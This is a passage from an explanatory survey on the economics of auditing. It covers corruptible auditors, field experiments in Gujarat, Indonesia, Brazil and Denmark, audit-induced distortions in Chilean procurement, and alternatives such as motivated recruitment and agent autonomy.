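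Rewards have two other drawbacks. An auditor who earns 100 for each violation has a reason to invent violations, or to threaten to. Kofman and Lawarree ruled this out by assuming that an auditor cannot falsify evidence without the agent's help, and remarked in 1996 that economists did not seem to have studied the problem. The principal also cannot tell which auditors need a reward to stay honest, so if one in ten would take a bribe, the principal must reward all ten to influence that one. Kofman and Lawarree therefore argued in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) that a principal may do better to tolerate some bribery, although dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent.

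### Two auditors who can expose each other

Using a second auditor can reduce what the principal must pay to get honest reports. In Kofman and Lawarree's prisoner's dilemma model, the principal sends two auditors to the same manager at the same time, and either of them may be corrupt. If their reports differ, the auditor who told the truth can prove it, and the principal rewards him and punishes the other.

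Suppose the manager has 100 to lose. He has to bribe both auditors, so he can offer each of them at most 50. An auditor who expects his colleague to be honest will refuse if the punishment for lying is more than 50. An auditor who expects his colleague to lie will refuse if the reward for exposing the lie is more than 50. If the punishment and the reward are both 51, each auditor does best to tell the truth whatever the other does. The principal then rarely pays the reward, because the reports agree.

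Two auditors cost twice as much as one, so the principal would like to send the second only occasionally and raise the punishment to compensate. Kofman and Lawarree showed that this can fail. Suppose a second auditor follows up a fifth of the reports that found nothing, and neither auditor knows whether he is the first. If each expects the other to take bribes, neither expects to be exposed, so no punishment, however severe, will deter them. An auditor who refuses a bribe gets the reward only if he is second, which has a probability of one in six. If the reward is 100, he will accept any bribe above about 17, and the manager can afford to pay up to 83.

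The principal can solve this by sometimes telling the second auditor that he is second. He then knows that the first auditor lied and that he can collect the reward by reporting the truth. He won't accept a bribe smaller than the reward, and the manager, who doesn't know what he has been told, cannot profitably offer that much. The first auditor therefore risks being exposed if he lies. If the principal informs half of the second auditors and pays a reward of 95, a punishment of just over 805 is enough to rule out collusion.

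Kofman and Lawarree had the US tax authority in mind, where confidentiality rules largely keep outsiders from checking an auditor's work. They acknowledged that their result requires auditors who cannot talk to each other, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. The result also requires the reward to be no larger than what the manager stands to lose.

Corrupt auditors also make the principal less willing to audit. If bribes suppress half of the findings in the inspection game, auditing a violation is worth an average of 25 to the principal instead of 50, and the violation rate doubles to 20%. If bribes suppress nearly all findings, an audit is never worth its cost, so the threat of one disappears. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise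 can be useless to a principal who cannot commit to auditing, even if the penalties for fraud are severe. They took this as an argument for independent external auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An external auditor may not be independent of the firm it audits. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

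In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Plants had been paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and barely read them. Industry had gone to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the results.

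The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
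- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. At those plants, auditors had reported 93% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths.

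Better auditors do not explain the difference, because several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants where the new rules applied. This also makes it unlikely that these auditors would be dishonest whatever their incentives.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (standard error 0.10). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

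The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. One measure of organic waste in water shows how pollution could fall without more plants complying. Among plants that did not send their waste water on for further treatment, the average was 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be a large improvement, but it would only bring the average down to about 148, still far above the limit.

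The regulator's penalties help explain which plants cut pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Almost all the reductions from honest reporting came from the dirtiest plants, where a severe penalty was likely.

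The design cannot show which part of the new system caused its effects, because every plant in the treatment group got all the parts. Randomly assigning auditors stopped plants from choosing a lenient one. Paying auditors from a central pool stopped plants from withholding payment, the higher fee made real measurements affordable, and the repeat readings made false ones risky. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and argued that some would fail alone. Higher pay without checks, for instance, would let auditors keep the money without taking real measurements.

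The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This comparison relies on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too.

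The bonus cannot be the whole explanation. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it. Auditors also began reporting higher pollution in the first year, when accuracy did not affect their pay. They may have feared losing their certificates or future assignments. If so, the repeat readings mattered more than the size of the bonus suggests.

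Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but their figure for the cost of reducing pollution was incomplete. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors whose work they checked. Nobody checked the colleges' own work, although they had no clients to lose among these plants because they never audited them.

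## Do audits change behaviour in the field?

In Gujarat every plant had to have an audit, and the experiment changed how honest the audits were. The theory also predicts something more basic, that agents behave better when an audit becomes more likely. This is hard to test because researchers have to find out what agents do when nobody audits them. In Indonesia, Brazil and Denmark they did this by paying for a measurement that the principal would not normally buy.

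### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money, typically about $8,800 per village, came from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. In each village an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by getting suppliers to inflate the quantities on receipts, or by billing the programme for work that villagers had done for free.

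Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Olken picked 283 villages at random, by subdistrict, and officials there learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would present their findings at a public village meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance of an audit. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but an official caught stealing risked disgrace and defeat at the next election.

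To measure theft, Olken sent his own engineers unannounced to every village once the road was finished. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Some sand and gravel always gets lost, so the team built four short test roads from known quantities to measure the loss. Missing spending is the difference between what the village reported spending and what the engineers estimated it had spent.

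In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from no effect to a fall of about 17 points. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the fall was 9.1 points (standard error 4.3). One of his checks effectively discarded about a quarter of the groups within which he had randomised. It reduced the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

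The threat of an audit, rather than the audit itself, seems to have caused the fall. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. More skilful building does not explain the result either, because features that cost little to get right, such as the road's gradient and the shape of the rocks, did not improve.

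Audits became 25 times as likely, yet missing spending fell by less than a third. The audit rate r was already at its maximum, so the weak term in the effort condition was either the chance of detection or the penalty. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but nearly all were breaches of procedure, such as a missing receipt or an unwritten tender. Few if any of these findings could have supported a prosecution, though they were informative, since villages with better paperwork had less money missing. Olken estimated that guaranteed audits cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

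An audit cost $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468 per village, so the programme paid for itself even with every village audited. Olken suspected that auditing fewer villages might be better value. On his figures, auditing about half of them would save more after costs if it still achieved at least two-thirds of the total reduction in missing spending.

### Villagers as auditors

Olken also tested whether villagers could control the teams themselves. Each team had to account for its spending at three public meetings. But Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head could invite his supporters. In some villages Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In others he added an anonymous comment form to the invitations, and a member of his staff read out a summary of the replies. He assigned villages to these schemes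 at random, independently of the audits.

The table shows how each scheme changed the share of spending that was missing from the road, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Scheme | All major items | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 (4.4) | −7.8 (5.3) | −7.7 (10.8) |
| Invitations | −2.1 (3.5) | +1.4 (3.8) | −18.7 (9.8) |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 (3.0) | −2.8 (3.4) | −9.9 (8.7) |

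Invitations raised attendance by about 40% but barely affected total theft. They seem to have reduced theft of wages, but wages made up only a fifth of spending on the road. A worker who discovers that the team billed for his unpaid labour can demand the money for himself, whereas the benefit of recovering stolen gravel is spread over the whole village. Fire alarms have the same weakness, because people complain about their own losses rather than shared ones. Olken found that invitations reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend, which gives this explanation some support.

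Comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the estimation method, when schoolchildren took them home, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Replies were more favourable in the villages where the heads did this, even though more money was missing there, so the heads had probably given the forms to people who supported the project.

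The experiment does not establish that audits work better overall than invitations to villagers, although it is often summarised that way. The point estimates favour audits, but the gap between the two effects is about 6 points, with a standard error of between 5 and 6. The announcement of an audit also promised a public reading of the findings, so the treatment may have raised the penalty as well as the audit rate.

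### The same audit risk in three kinds of work

Since 2003 the CGU, Brazil's federal audit agency, has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they spent federal money. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, used this programme to test the effect of a temporary increase in audit risk. In May 2009 the agency wrote to the mayors of 120 randomly chosen municipalities to say it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk for that year to 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. After the year, the researchers compared the auditors' findings in those 30 municipalities with findings from 30 others drawn at the same time. Some analyses added 60 more to the comparison group, drawn two months earlier.

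The higher audit risk reduced corruption in public purchasing. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved fell by about 10 points. Most of the reduction came from purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier.

The threat of an audit had no detectable effect on health care, where many patients reported that they could not see a doctor or dentist when they needed one, or that the health post was closed when it should have been open. It also had no detectable effect on Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families, but most people in that programme were already following the rules.

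Zamboni and Litschig attribute the pattern to differences in penalties and in how easily wrongdoing can be proved. Purchasing officials must document every step, and they can face fines and prison. Health workers risk at most their jobs, and if a patient says the post was closed, the staff can deny it and the auditor cannot tell who is right. In the effort condition, D and s are both low for health care, so raising r achieves little. For the cash benefit, programme managers and neighbours can see roughly how much a family earns and how many children it has, so a cheat risks exposure even without an audit.

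This explanation fits the theory well, but the experiment varied only the audit risk. Purchasing, health care and cash benefits differ in many other ways, and any of those differences might explain the pattern. Zamboni and Litschig also could not rule out that officials shifted corruption to non-federal money or postponed it until the year was over. *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018) found that mayors requested less money for infrastructure when audits were more likely, so they may also have avoided scrutiny by doing less.

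### Income that somebody else reports

A tax office is in a similar position to the managers of the cash benefit when someone else reports a taxpayer's income to it. Employers report wages and banks report interest, so a taxpayer who leaves these out contradicts a document the office already has. The office has no such document for much of what a self-employed plumber earns.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran an experiment on tax audits in Denmark with a representative sample of over 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

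The audits uncovered almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on only about 2% of their income, and that nearly 90% of the evasion was on the 5% they reported themselves. The true rate for self-reported income could be higher, because even a thorough audit can miss a cash payment.

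According to Kleven and colleagues, audits substantially raised the self-reported income that people declared the next year. The letters also raised it, and the effect was larger when the stated audit probability was higher. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing the role of r, because the letters varied the stated probability while the penalties for evasion stayed the same.

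NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reports make it difficult, not because their citizens are unwilling to cheat. A principal can therefore gain more from an independent record of the agent's work than from additional audits. But the record must come from someone with no reason to falsify it. An employer and a worker can defeat third-party reporting by agreeing on cash wages, much as an auditor and a manager can defeat an audit by colluding.

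### After the auditors have left

It isn't obvious why a past audit should make anyone more honest. Brazil chooses municipalities to audit by lottery and exempts those just audited from the next few draws. A mayor who already knew the exact odds would learn nothing more about them from being picked.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. They could observe corruption only where auditors had been, so they used 983 audits from 2006 to 2013 to compare municipalities on their first audit with those audited before. Because a lottery decided which municipalities were audited, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. They counted the irregularities that the auditors classed as corruption, such as fake receipts or payment for unfinished buildings. Municipalities with a previous audit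 had 7.9% fewer (95% confidence interval about 2% to 13%). Irregularities that the auditors classed as mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored medicines, did not fall measurably.

Avis and colleagues think that mayors did not know the odds of an audit and learned about them from experience. The number of audit lotteries varied between one and seven a year with the federal budget, so a mayor could not work out the risk over a four-year term. Audits of neighbouring municipalities also had an effect where local media could spread the news. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5% in a municipality with an AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in one with no local media.

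If this is right, the figure of 7.9% understates the effect in one respect, because nearby audits had also frightened some of the comparison group. But it may also overstate the benefit of the whole programme. Mayors who see few audits should conclude that the risk is low and steal more, which would widen the gap between the two groups without making anyone more honest.

The estimate also depends on the auditors' ability to find corruption, whereas Olken used separate engineers to measure it. A mayor who had learned to hide theft better would therefore appear to steal less. Avis and colleagues found no sign that corruption had moved to other methods or that spending had shifted to sectors where theft is harder to detect, but acknowledged that they could not completely rule this out. They valued the reduction at about 355,000 reais per municipality per year, not counting effects on neighbours.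 That calculation assumes that 7.9% fewer irregularities means 7.9% less money stolen, though a mayor could give up many small frauds and keep one large one.

### Deterrence or removal?

An audit can reduce corruption by deterring officials or by removing dishonest ones. The distinction matters to a principal who cannot easily replace its agents. In Indonesia and in the Brazilian threat experiment, the improvement came before the audits that officials had been warned about, so deterrence probably caused it. After an actual audit, deterrence and removal could both contribute. Earlier research on the Brazilian lottery showed that voters used the published reports to punish corrupt mayors and reward honest ones.

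To isolate deterrence, Avis and colleagues looked at mayors who were audited twice within one term, before voters had a chance to remove them. These mayors had 12.7% fewer corrupt irregularities than mayors facing a first audit (standard error 5.0). Among re-elected mayors, whom voters had been able to judge, those with an earlier audit had 14.9% fewer. The small difference between 12.7% and 14.9% is a rough estimate of what voters added by choosing better mayors, but the data are also consistent with an effect as large as 15%.

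Fear of prosecution seems to have mattered more than fear of voters. Second-term mayors, who cannot stand again, responded at least as strongly as first-term mayors, although the comparison is imprecise. An audit also raised the annual probability of a police operation or a conviction for corruption by about 20%, from 2.9% to roughly 3.5%. Avis and colleagues estimated a mathematical model of mayors and voters, in which 72% of the reduction in corruption comes from legal and other consequences unrelated to elections, 28% from fear of losing an election and less than 1% from the replacement of mayors.

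The last figure is low partly because few mayors in the sample had won re-election after an audit. Among those who had, the model implies that voters' choices reduced corruption by 2.4%. The exact shares also depend on the model's assumptions, including how mayors update their beliefs about the risk.

Officials below the mayor may respond differently. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior bureaucrats in Brazilian municipalities kept their posts after audits, although the law provides for severe penalties. They found improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

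### How long the effects last

The improvement Ferrali and Kim found lasted four years. The effect on corruption may have lasted longer. Avis and colleagues found that corruption was 7.8% lower when the audit had taken place one term earlier and 7.4% lower when it had taken place two or more terms earlier. The standard errors are 3.5 and 4.1, so the effect could still have faded considerably.

Zamboni and Litschig describe research by Bobonis and colleagues on municipal audits in Puerto Rico, which follow a known timetable. Municipalities audited just before an election had about 67% less corruption in the short run than those audited just after one, but the difference had disappeared by the next round of audits. Mayors can tell from a timetable when they will be safe from audit, but they can't predict a lottery. This may be why the effect lasted in Brazil, though the two programmes differ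 in too many ways to be sure.

Monitoring can also fail because the people running it lose interest. In Buenos Aires, the prices that public hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by about 15% when the city began to check them, and were still about 10% lower nine months later. An Indian programme that recorded whether nurses came to work improved attendance at first, but after 18 months it had no effect because administrators had undermined it. In another Indian experiment, which used technology to monitor health workers' attendance, absence stayed lower for almost the whole pilot.

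Olken's experiment covered a single building project. He warned that villages and auditors who met repeatedly might learn to exchange bribes, and suggested rotating auditors. In Gujarat, pollution was still lower about six months after the last audits, but nobody measured it after that.

### Hidden at a price

In all of these settings, someone could pay to find out all or much of the truth, so the results apply to output that is expensive to observe. They give no reason to expect audits to improve work whose quality no investigator can judge. Brazilian health care came closest to that situation, because auditors could rely only on what patients told them, and the threat of an audit had no measurable effect there.

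Most of the improvements were also in honesty rather than care, since the road teams and the taxpayers, unlike a careless officer on patrol, already knew the truth. None of these experiments shows that audits make people think harder about difficult decisions. The attendance programmes dealt with effort, but anyone can verify attendance by checking whether the nurse is there, and a nurse who shows up may still treat her patients carelessly.

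The police department could test directly whether audits change behaviour by telling some randomly chosen officers that detectives will reinvestigate a tenth of their stops. Detectives would then have to reinvestigate a random sample of stops by all officers, including those who were not warned. With the error rates used earlier, care reduces wrong decisions from 40% to 10%, and a few dozen stops in each group would probably be enough to reveal a difference that large. If the warning reduced errors only from 12% to 10%, the department would need several thousand reinvestigations in each group to detect the difference reliably.

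## What does auditing distort, and what can take its place?

If detectives reinvestigated a tenth of all stops, officers would probably take more care over them. But that may leave officers less time for work that no detective can reinvestigate, such as calming a quarrel between neighbours before it turns into a fight.

Under the informativeness principle, a principal should use any information that reveals more about what the agent did. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016) describes a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom as an important caveat to this approach. When an agent divides her time between several tasks, the best contract may have to weaken the reward for a task the principal can measure, to protect her effort on the others.

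Suppose an extra hour of checking stories is worth 40 to the department and an hour of settling quarrels is worth 60. Only the checking can be audited. When audits push the officer to do an extra hour of it, she takes half of that hour from her breaks and half from the quarrels. The department therefore gains 40 and loses 30, so the extra hour is worth only 10. In symbols, the best reward per hour for the audited task is

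b = p − kq

where p is the value of an hour on the audited task, q is the value of an hour on the other task, and k is the time that each extra audited hour takes away from the other task. A penalty that the officer avoids by checking counts as a reward. If checking were her only duty, the best reward would be 40. If each extra hour of checking took 40 minutes from the quarrels, it would be zero, and if it took any more, the department would do better not to audit her at all. This version leaves out the cost of audits and the officer's dislike of risk, both of which weaken the case for strong incentives further.

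The argument depends on k. If an officer already ignores quarrels, auditing her stops takes no time away from them, so k is zero and the department loses nothing by auditing. Weak incentives are best for people who would do a reasonable amount of the unaudited work on a flat salary. The tasks can also help each other. If officers check stories by talking to residents, and those conversations prevent quarrels, k is negative and the reward should be higher than 40.

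A principal can also divide the work, as Holmström and Milgrom suggested, by giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary. This is difficult when both kinds of work occur in the same encounter.

Sometimes the agent puts effort into something that has no value. MacLeod and Tan recount how Lincoln Electric paid its typists per keystroke until it found one of them hitting the same key over and over during her lunch break.

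### Why audits drift towards paperwork

Auditors also have to choose what to check. Suppose reinvestigating a stop costs 500, while having a clerk check that the officer filled in the form costs 20. The department could then check every form twice for less than it would cost to reinvestigate one stop in ten. The clerk's findings are also harder to dispute, because anyone can see whether a box is empty, while two experienced detectives may disagree about whether a man's story was credible. An audit office that needs findings it can defend will therefore tend to check forms, and officers will have the strongest incentives to do their paperwork, which is the least important part of their job.

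Paperwork can be informative, as it was in Olken's Indonesian villages. It may become less informative once people know that auditors rely on it, because someone who steals gravel can still keep the receipts in order.

The accounting scholar Michael Power built a broader argument on this tendency in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, which examined Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor cannot judge whether a lecture was good, so he checks whether the university has a system for ensuring good lectures. The university then has to create such a system, with written aims, review meetings and minutes, and the auditor checks those records. Power thought this mostly produces reassurance. When a scandal reveals that the reassurance was false, people blame the particular auditors and demand more auditing, so failures do little to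 discredit the practice. Staff may keep the records separate from their real work, so that the audit achieves little, or they may reorganise their work around what auditors can see, possibly for the worse.

Power supported this with cases and institutional history but few measured effects. He did not compare similar organisations with and without audits, so his book cannot show how much good work is lost or whether the audits prevented something worse. His two outcomes also fit almost any evidence, since staff behaviour either changes or it doesn't. Researchers who took their own measurements found that audits reduced pollution in Gujarat and theft in Indonesia. Power's argument is more useful as a testable prediction that people will move away from whatever auditors examine most closely.

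### Avoiding what auditors check

This happened in Chile, where public bodies can buy through an auction open to any qualified firm or, if they can give one of 21 permitted reasons, contract directly with a supplier they choose. The government was promoting auctions, which accounted for 64% of spending, compared with 18% for direct contracts. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) examined what public bodies did after the national comptroller audited them.

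In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller gave each body a secret score based mainly on its size, and audited a larger share of those above certain cutoffs. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it, but should otherwise have been similar. They spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their money through auctions that year, and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. Since the comptroller did not audit every body above a cutoff, the effect of an actual audit was presumably larger, but the data are too noisy to show by how much.

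More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials described as emergencies, a label that is hard to disprove afterwards. Officials mostly replaced auctions that had more than three bidders with contracts that needed only one quote. Firms that had not sold to the same body before became less likely to win a contract. Prices rose by 10–15%, but Gerardino and colleagues could estimate this only for a small group of products with clear units, such as litres of fuel, where the shift to direct contracts was large.

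The comptroller had expected audits to encourage auctions, if they had any effect. To find out what had gone wrong, it had its auditors apply the same protocol to 105 purchases in 2015 and recorded every check they made.

| Average per purchase | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Chance of a formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

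The third row, calculated from the first two, shows that officials made mistakes at about the same rate under both procedures. Auctions led to more infractions because they have more steps for auditors to check. The differences in checks and infractions barely changed when Gerardino and colleagues compared purchases of similar size and type.

Officials had reason to care about these findings, although formal punishment was rare. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, fewer than 20% thought that dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after an infraction. But 73% considered the overall consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. Two-thirds thought their supervisor was very likely to reprimand them, and about half expected to feel inadequate. The penalty D in the effort condition therefore included shame and worry about careers, neither of which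 the comptroller set.

The shift was about half as large in the second year. Other bodies may have learned the same lesson by then, through their own audits or from colleagues elsewhere. Gerardino and colleagues found little support for two other explanations. Officials did not expect fewer audits after the first one, and an audit took a median of only five hours of their time.

To remove the distortion, the comptroller would have to make the expected penalty equal under both procedures. If auditors picked 19 steps of each auction at random, they would find about 1.7 infractions, roughly as many as in a direct contract. They could also check emergency claims much more closely, or penalise minor infractions in auctions less. Prendergast's visa office faced a similar problem, since its officers granted visas to avoid complaints.

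### Buying less

Officials can also avoid trouble with auditors by buying less. DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016) describes Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros's study of health spending under Brazil's lottery audits. Over-invoicing and manipulated purchasing fell, but public spending fell so much that corruption per dollar spent increased. Hospital bed availability and immunisation coverage also got worse.

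*The Dark Side of the Contract* (Lichand and Fernandes, 2019) examines contracts between municipalities and suppliers in the state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015. When only the officials had experienced an audit, spending in new contracts fell by as much as 29% and the probability of over-invoicing by at least 29%. When only the supplier had experienced an audit elsewhere, spending rose by as much as 23% and the probability of over-invoicing by at least 47%. Suppliers had apparently moved to places where officials were still willing to deal with them. Audits appear to reduce the probability of over-invoicing by about 6% if this movement is ignored, but to raise it by 0.65%, which is close to no change, if it is taken into account. Earlier estimates from the same audit programme may therefore overstate how much corruption it prevented.

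Officials might have spent less because they could no longer steal, or because they feared that auditors would mistake an honest error for corruption. Some randomly chosen municipalities had received training in financial management. Trained officials made fewer invoicing mistakes and did not cut spending in new contracts, which suggests that fear of honest errors explains part of the decline. But audits increased over-invoicing in existing contracts, especially among trained officials, so some of them may have learned where auditors were less likely to look.

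Whether patients suffered is less clear. Lichand and Fernandes found more preventable deaths in the year after an audit within 75 kilometres. Ramos, Nichter and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality*, found fewer child deaths in municipalities that had themselves been audited. They used death records from 2001 to 2015 and the random selection of 1,949 municipalities for audit, and estimated that an audit reduced child deaths by 0.48 a year per municipality (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.81), or about 6%.

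Both results could be right if audits disrupt purchasing at first and make it more honest later. Ramos and colleagues found no significant effect in the first year and the largest effect, 0.84 fewer deaths, in the tenth. But neither study tests this explanation. Also, if suppliers moved to municipalities without audits, those municipalities are an imperfect comparison group. In Zamboni and Litschig's experiment, the threat of an audit had no detectable effect on patients' access to care. The evidence that audits make officials spend less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harm patients.

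### Control as a sign of distrust

Auditing may also make people less willing to do good work voluntarily. The best-known evidence comes from a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006). In one version, which Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) describe in a replication, the agent has 120 units of money and decides how many to give to the principal, who receives two for each unit given. Before the agent decides, the principal can require a transfer of at least 10 units. A selfish agent would then give 10 units instead of nothing, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose this minimum.

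Kosfeld and Falk found that most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. According to the 2004 working paper *Distrust*, most principals chose not to impose one.

Whether control benefits the principal depends on how many agents would otherwise give nothing and how much the others cut back in response. Suppose four agents in ten would give nothing unless forced. Requiring every agent to give at least 10 units then gains the principal an average of 4 units per agent. If the other six resent the requirement and each give 5 units less, the principal loses an average of 3 and still comes out ahead. If they each give 8 less, the average loss is 4.8, and the principal would have done better without the requirement.

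Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these were usually too small to significantly undermine its benefits. A compulsory minimum also differs from an audit, because an officer audited by lottery has less reason to feel distrusted than a player whose partner chose to restrict her. The experiments therefore suggest that principals should be careful about how they introduce audits, but give little reason to abandon them.

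### Recruiting people who care

A principal could instead look for agents who will take care without being audited. Prendergast developed this idea in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), starting from Wilson's remark that "what is surprising is that bureaucrats work at all". In the model, officials earn a flat wage unless they are dismissed, and they differ in how much they care about their clients. Prendergast found that a biased official usually works harder than one who shares the principal's aims exactly.

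A patient who might need heart surgery wants it only if he is really ill, so he benefits from an accurate diagnosis. A doctor who cares about him more than the health service does will diagnose him more carefully. But a tax evader benefits if the inspector is careless, and a sympathetic inspector has less reason to look closely, so the tax office should hire people who dislike evaders.

Suppose half of visa applicants qualify, and the office reverses every wrongful refusal after a complaint, so all qualified applicants eventually get a visa. An officer who is right 90% of the time also admits 10% of the unqualified, so 55% of applicants succeed overall. If she is careless and right only 60% of the time, 70% succeed. Applicants as a group do better with careless officers because complaints correct only the errors that hurt applicants. An officer who sympathises with applicants therefore has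 a reason to be careless, while one who wants to keep unqualified people out has a reason to study the files.

Prendergast assumes here that officers cannot hide their findings from the office. If they could, an officer hostile to applicants might refuse everyone without opening a file and leave the office to deal with the complaints.

Attracting the right applicants is also difficult. If the office cannot see applicants' motives and the applicants' views differ enough, the job attracts the people the office most wants and those it least wants, while people with moderate views stay away. The visa office would get some recruits who want to keep unqualified people out and others who want to let everyone in. Higher wages give each employee a stronger reason to work, but they also attract people who only want the money, so average effort can fall.

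Recruiting people for their motives has the clearest advantage over auditing when no investigation can show whether the work was good, as with the attention a nurse pays to her patients. It works badly when motives are hard to judge in an interview. Even in Prendergast's model, it does not fully replace auditing, because the office still investigates complaints and dismisses officials for errors.

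### Giving agents more freedom

If audits mainly enforce procedures, a principal can drop some procedures and let agents use their judgement. Rasul and Rogger compared organisations in Nigeria's civil service and found that those giving staff more autonomy completed more of their public projects, while those relying more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. They did not assign management styles at random, so some managers may have monitored staff more closely because projects were already going badly.

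An experiment by Bandiera and co-authors with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, provides better evidence of cause and effect. They shifted authority over purchases from the government's monitors to some officers, and offered some a bonus for good performance. Officers with more authority paid lower prices without buying worse goods, and the gain was larger where monitors tended to delay approvals. Bonuses had little effect except where monitors did not cause delays, presumably because an officer cannot earn a bonus for quick, cheap purchases if someone else holds them up.

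Research elsewhere is mixed. Gerardino and colleagues cite several studies in which officials with more discretion got better value, particularly in countries with capable governments, and others in which auctions led to lower prices or more productive suppliers than direct contracts. Whether discretion saves money depends partly on how many officials are dishonest. If it lets honest officials save 10% on each purchase and dishonest ones overcharge by 30%, it saves money overall as long as fewer than a quarter are dishonest.

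Researchers in the Punjab experiment could also compare the prices of similar goods afterwards, which many principals cannot do. A principal that can make such comparisons can relax its rules and still notice if officers abuse their freedom. Greater freedom is riskier in police patrol or social work, where abuse may leave no trace in the results.

### Relying on a supervisor's judgement

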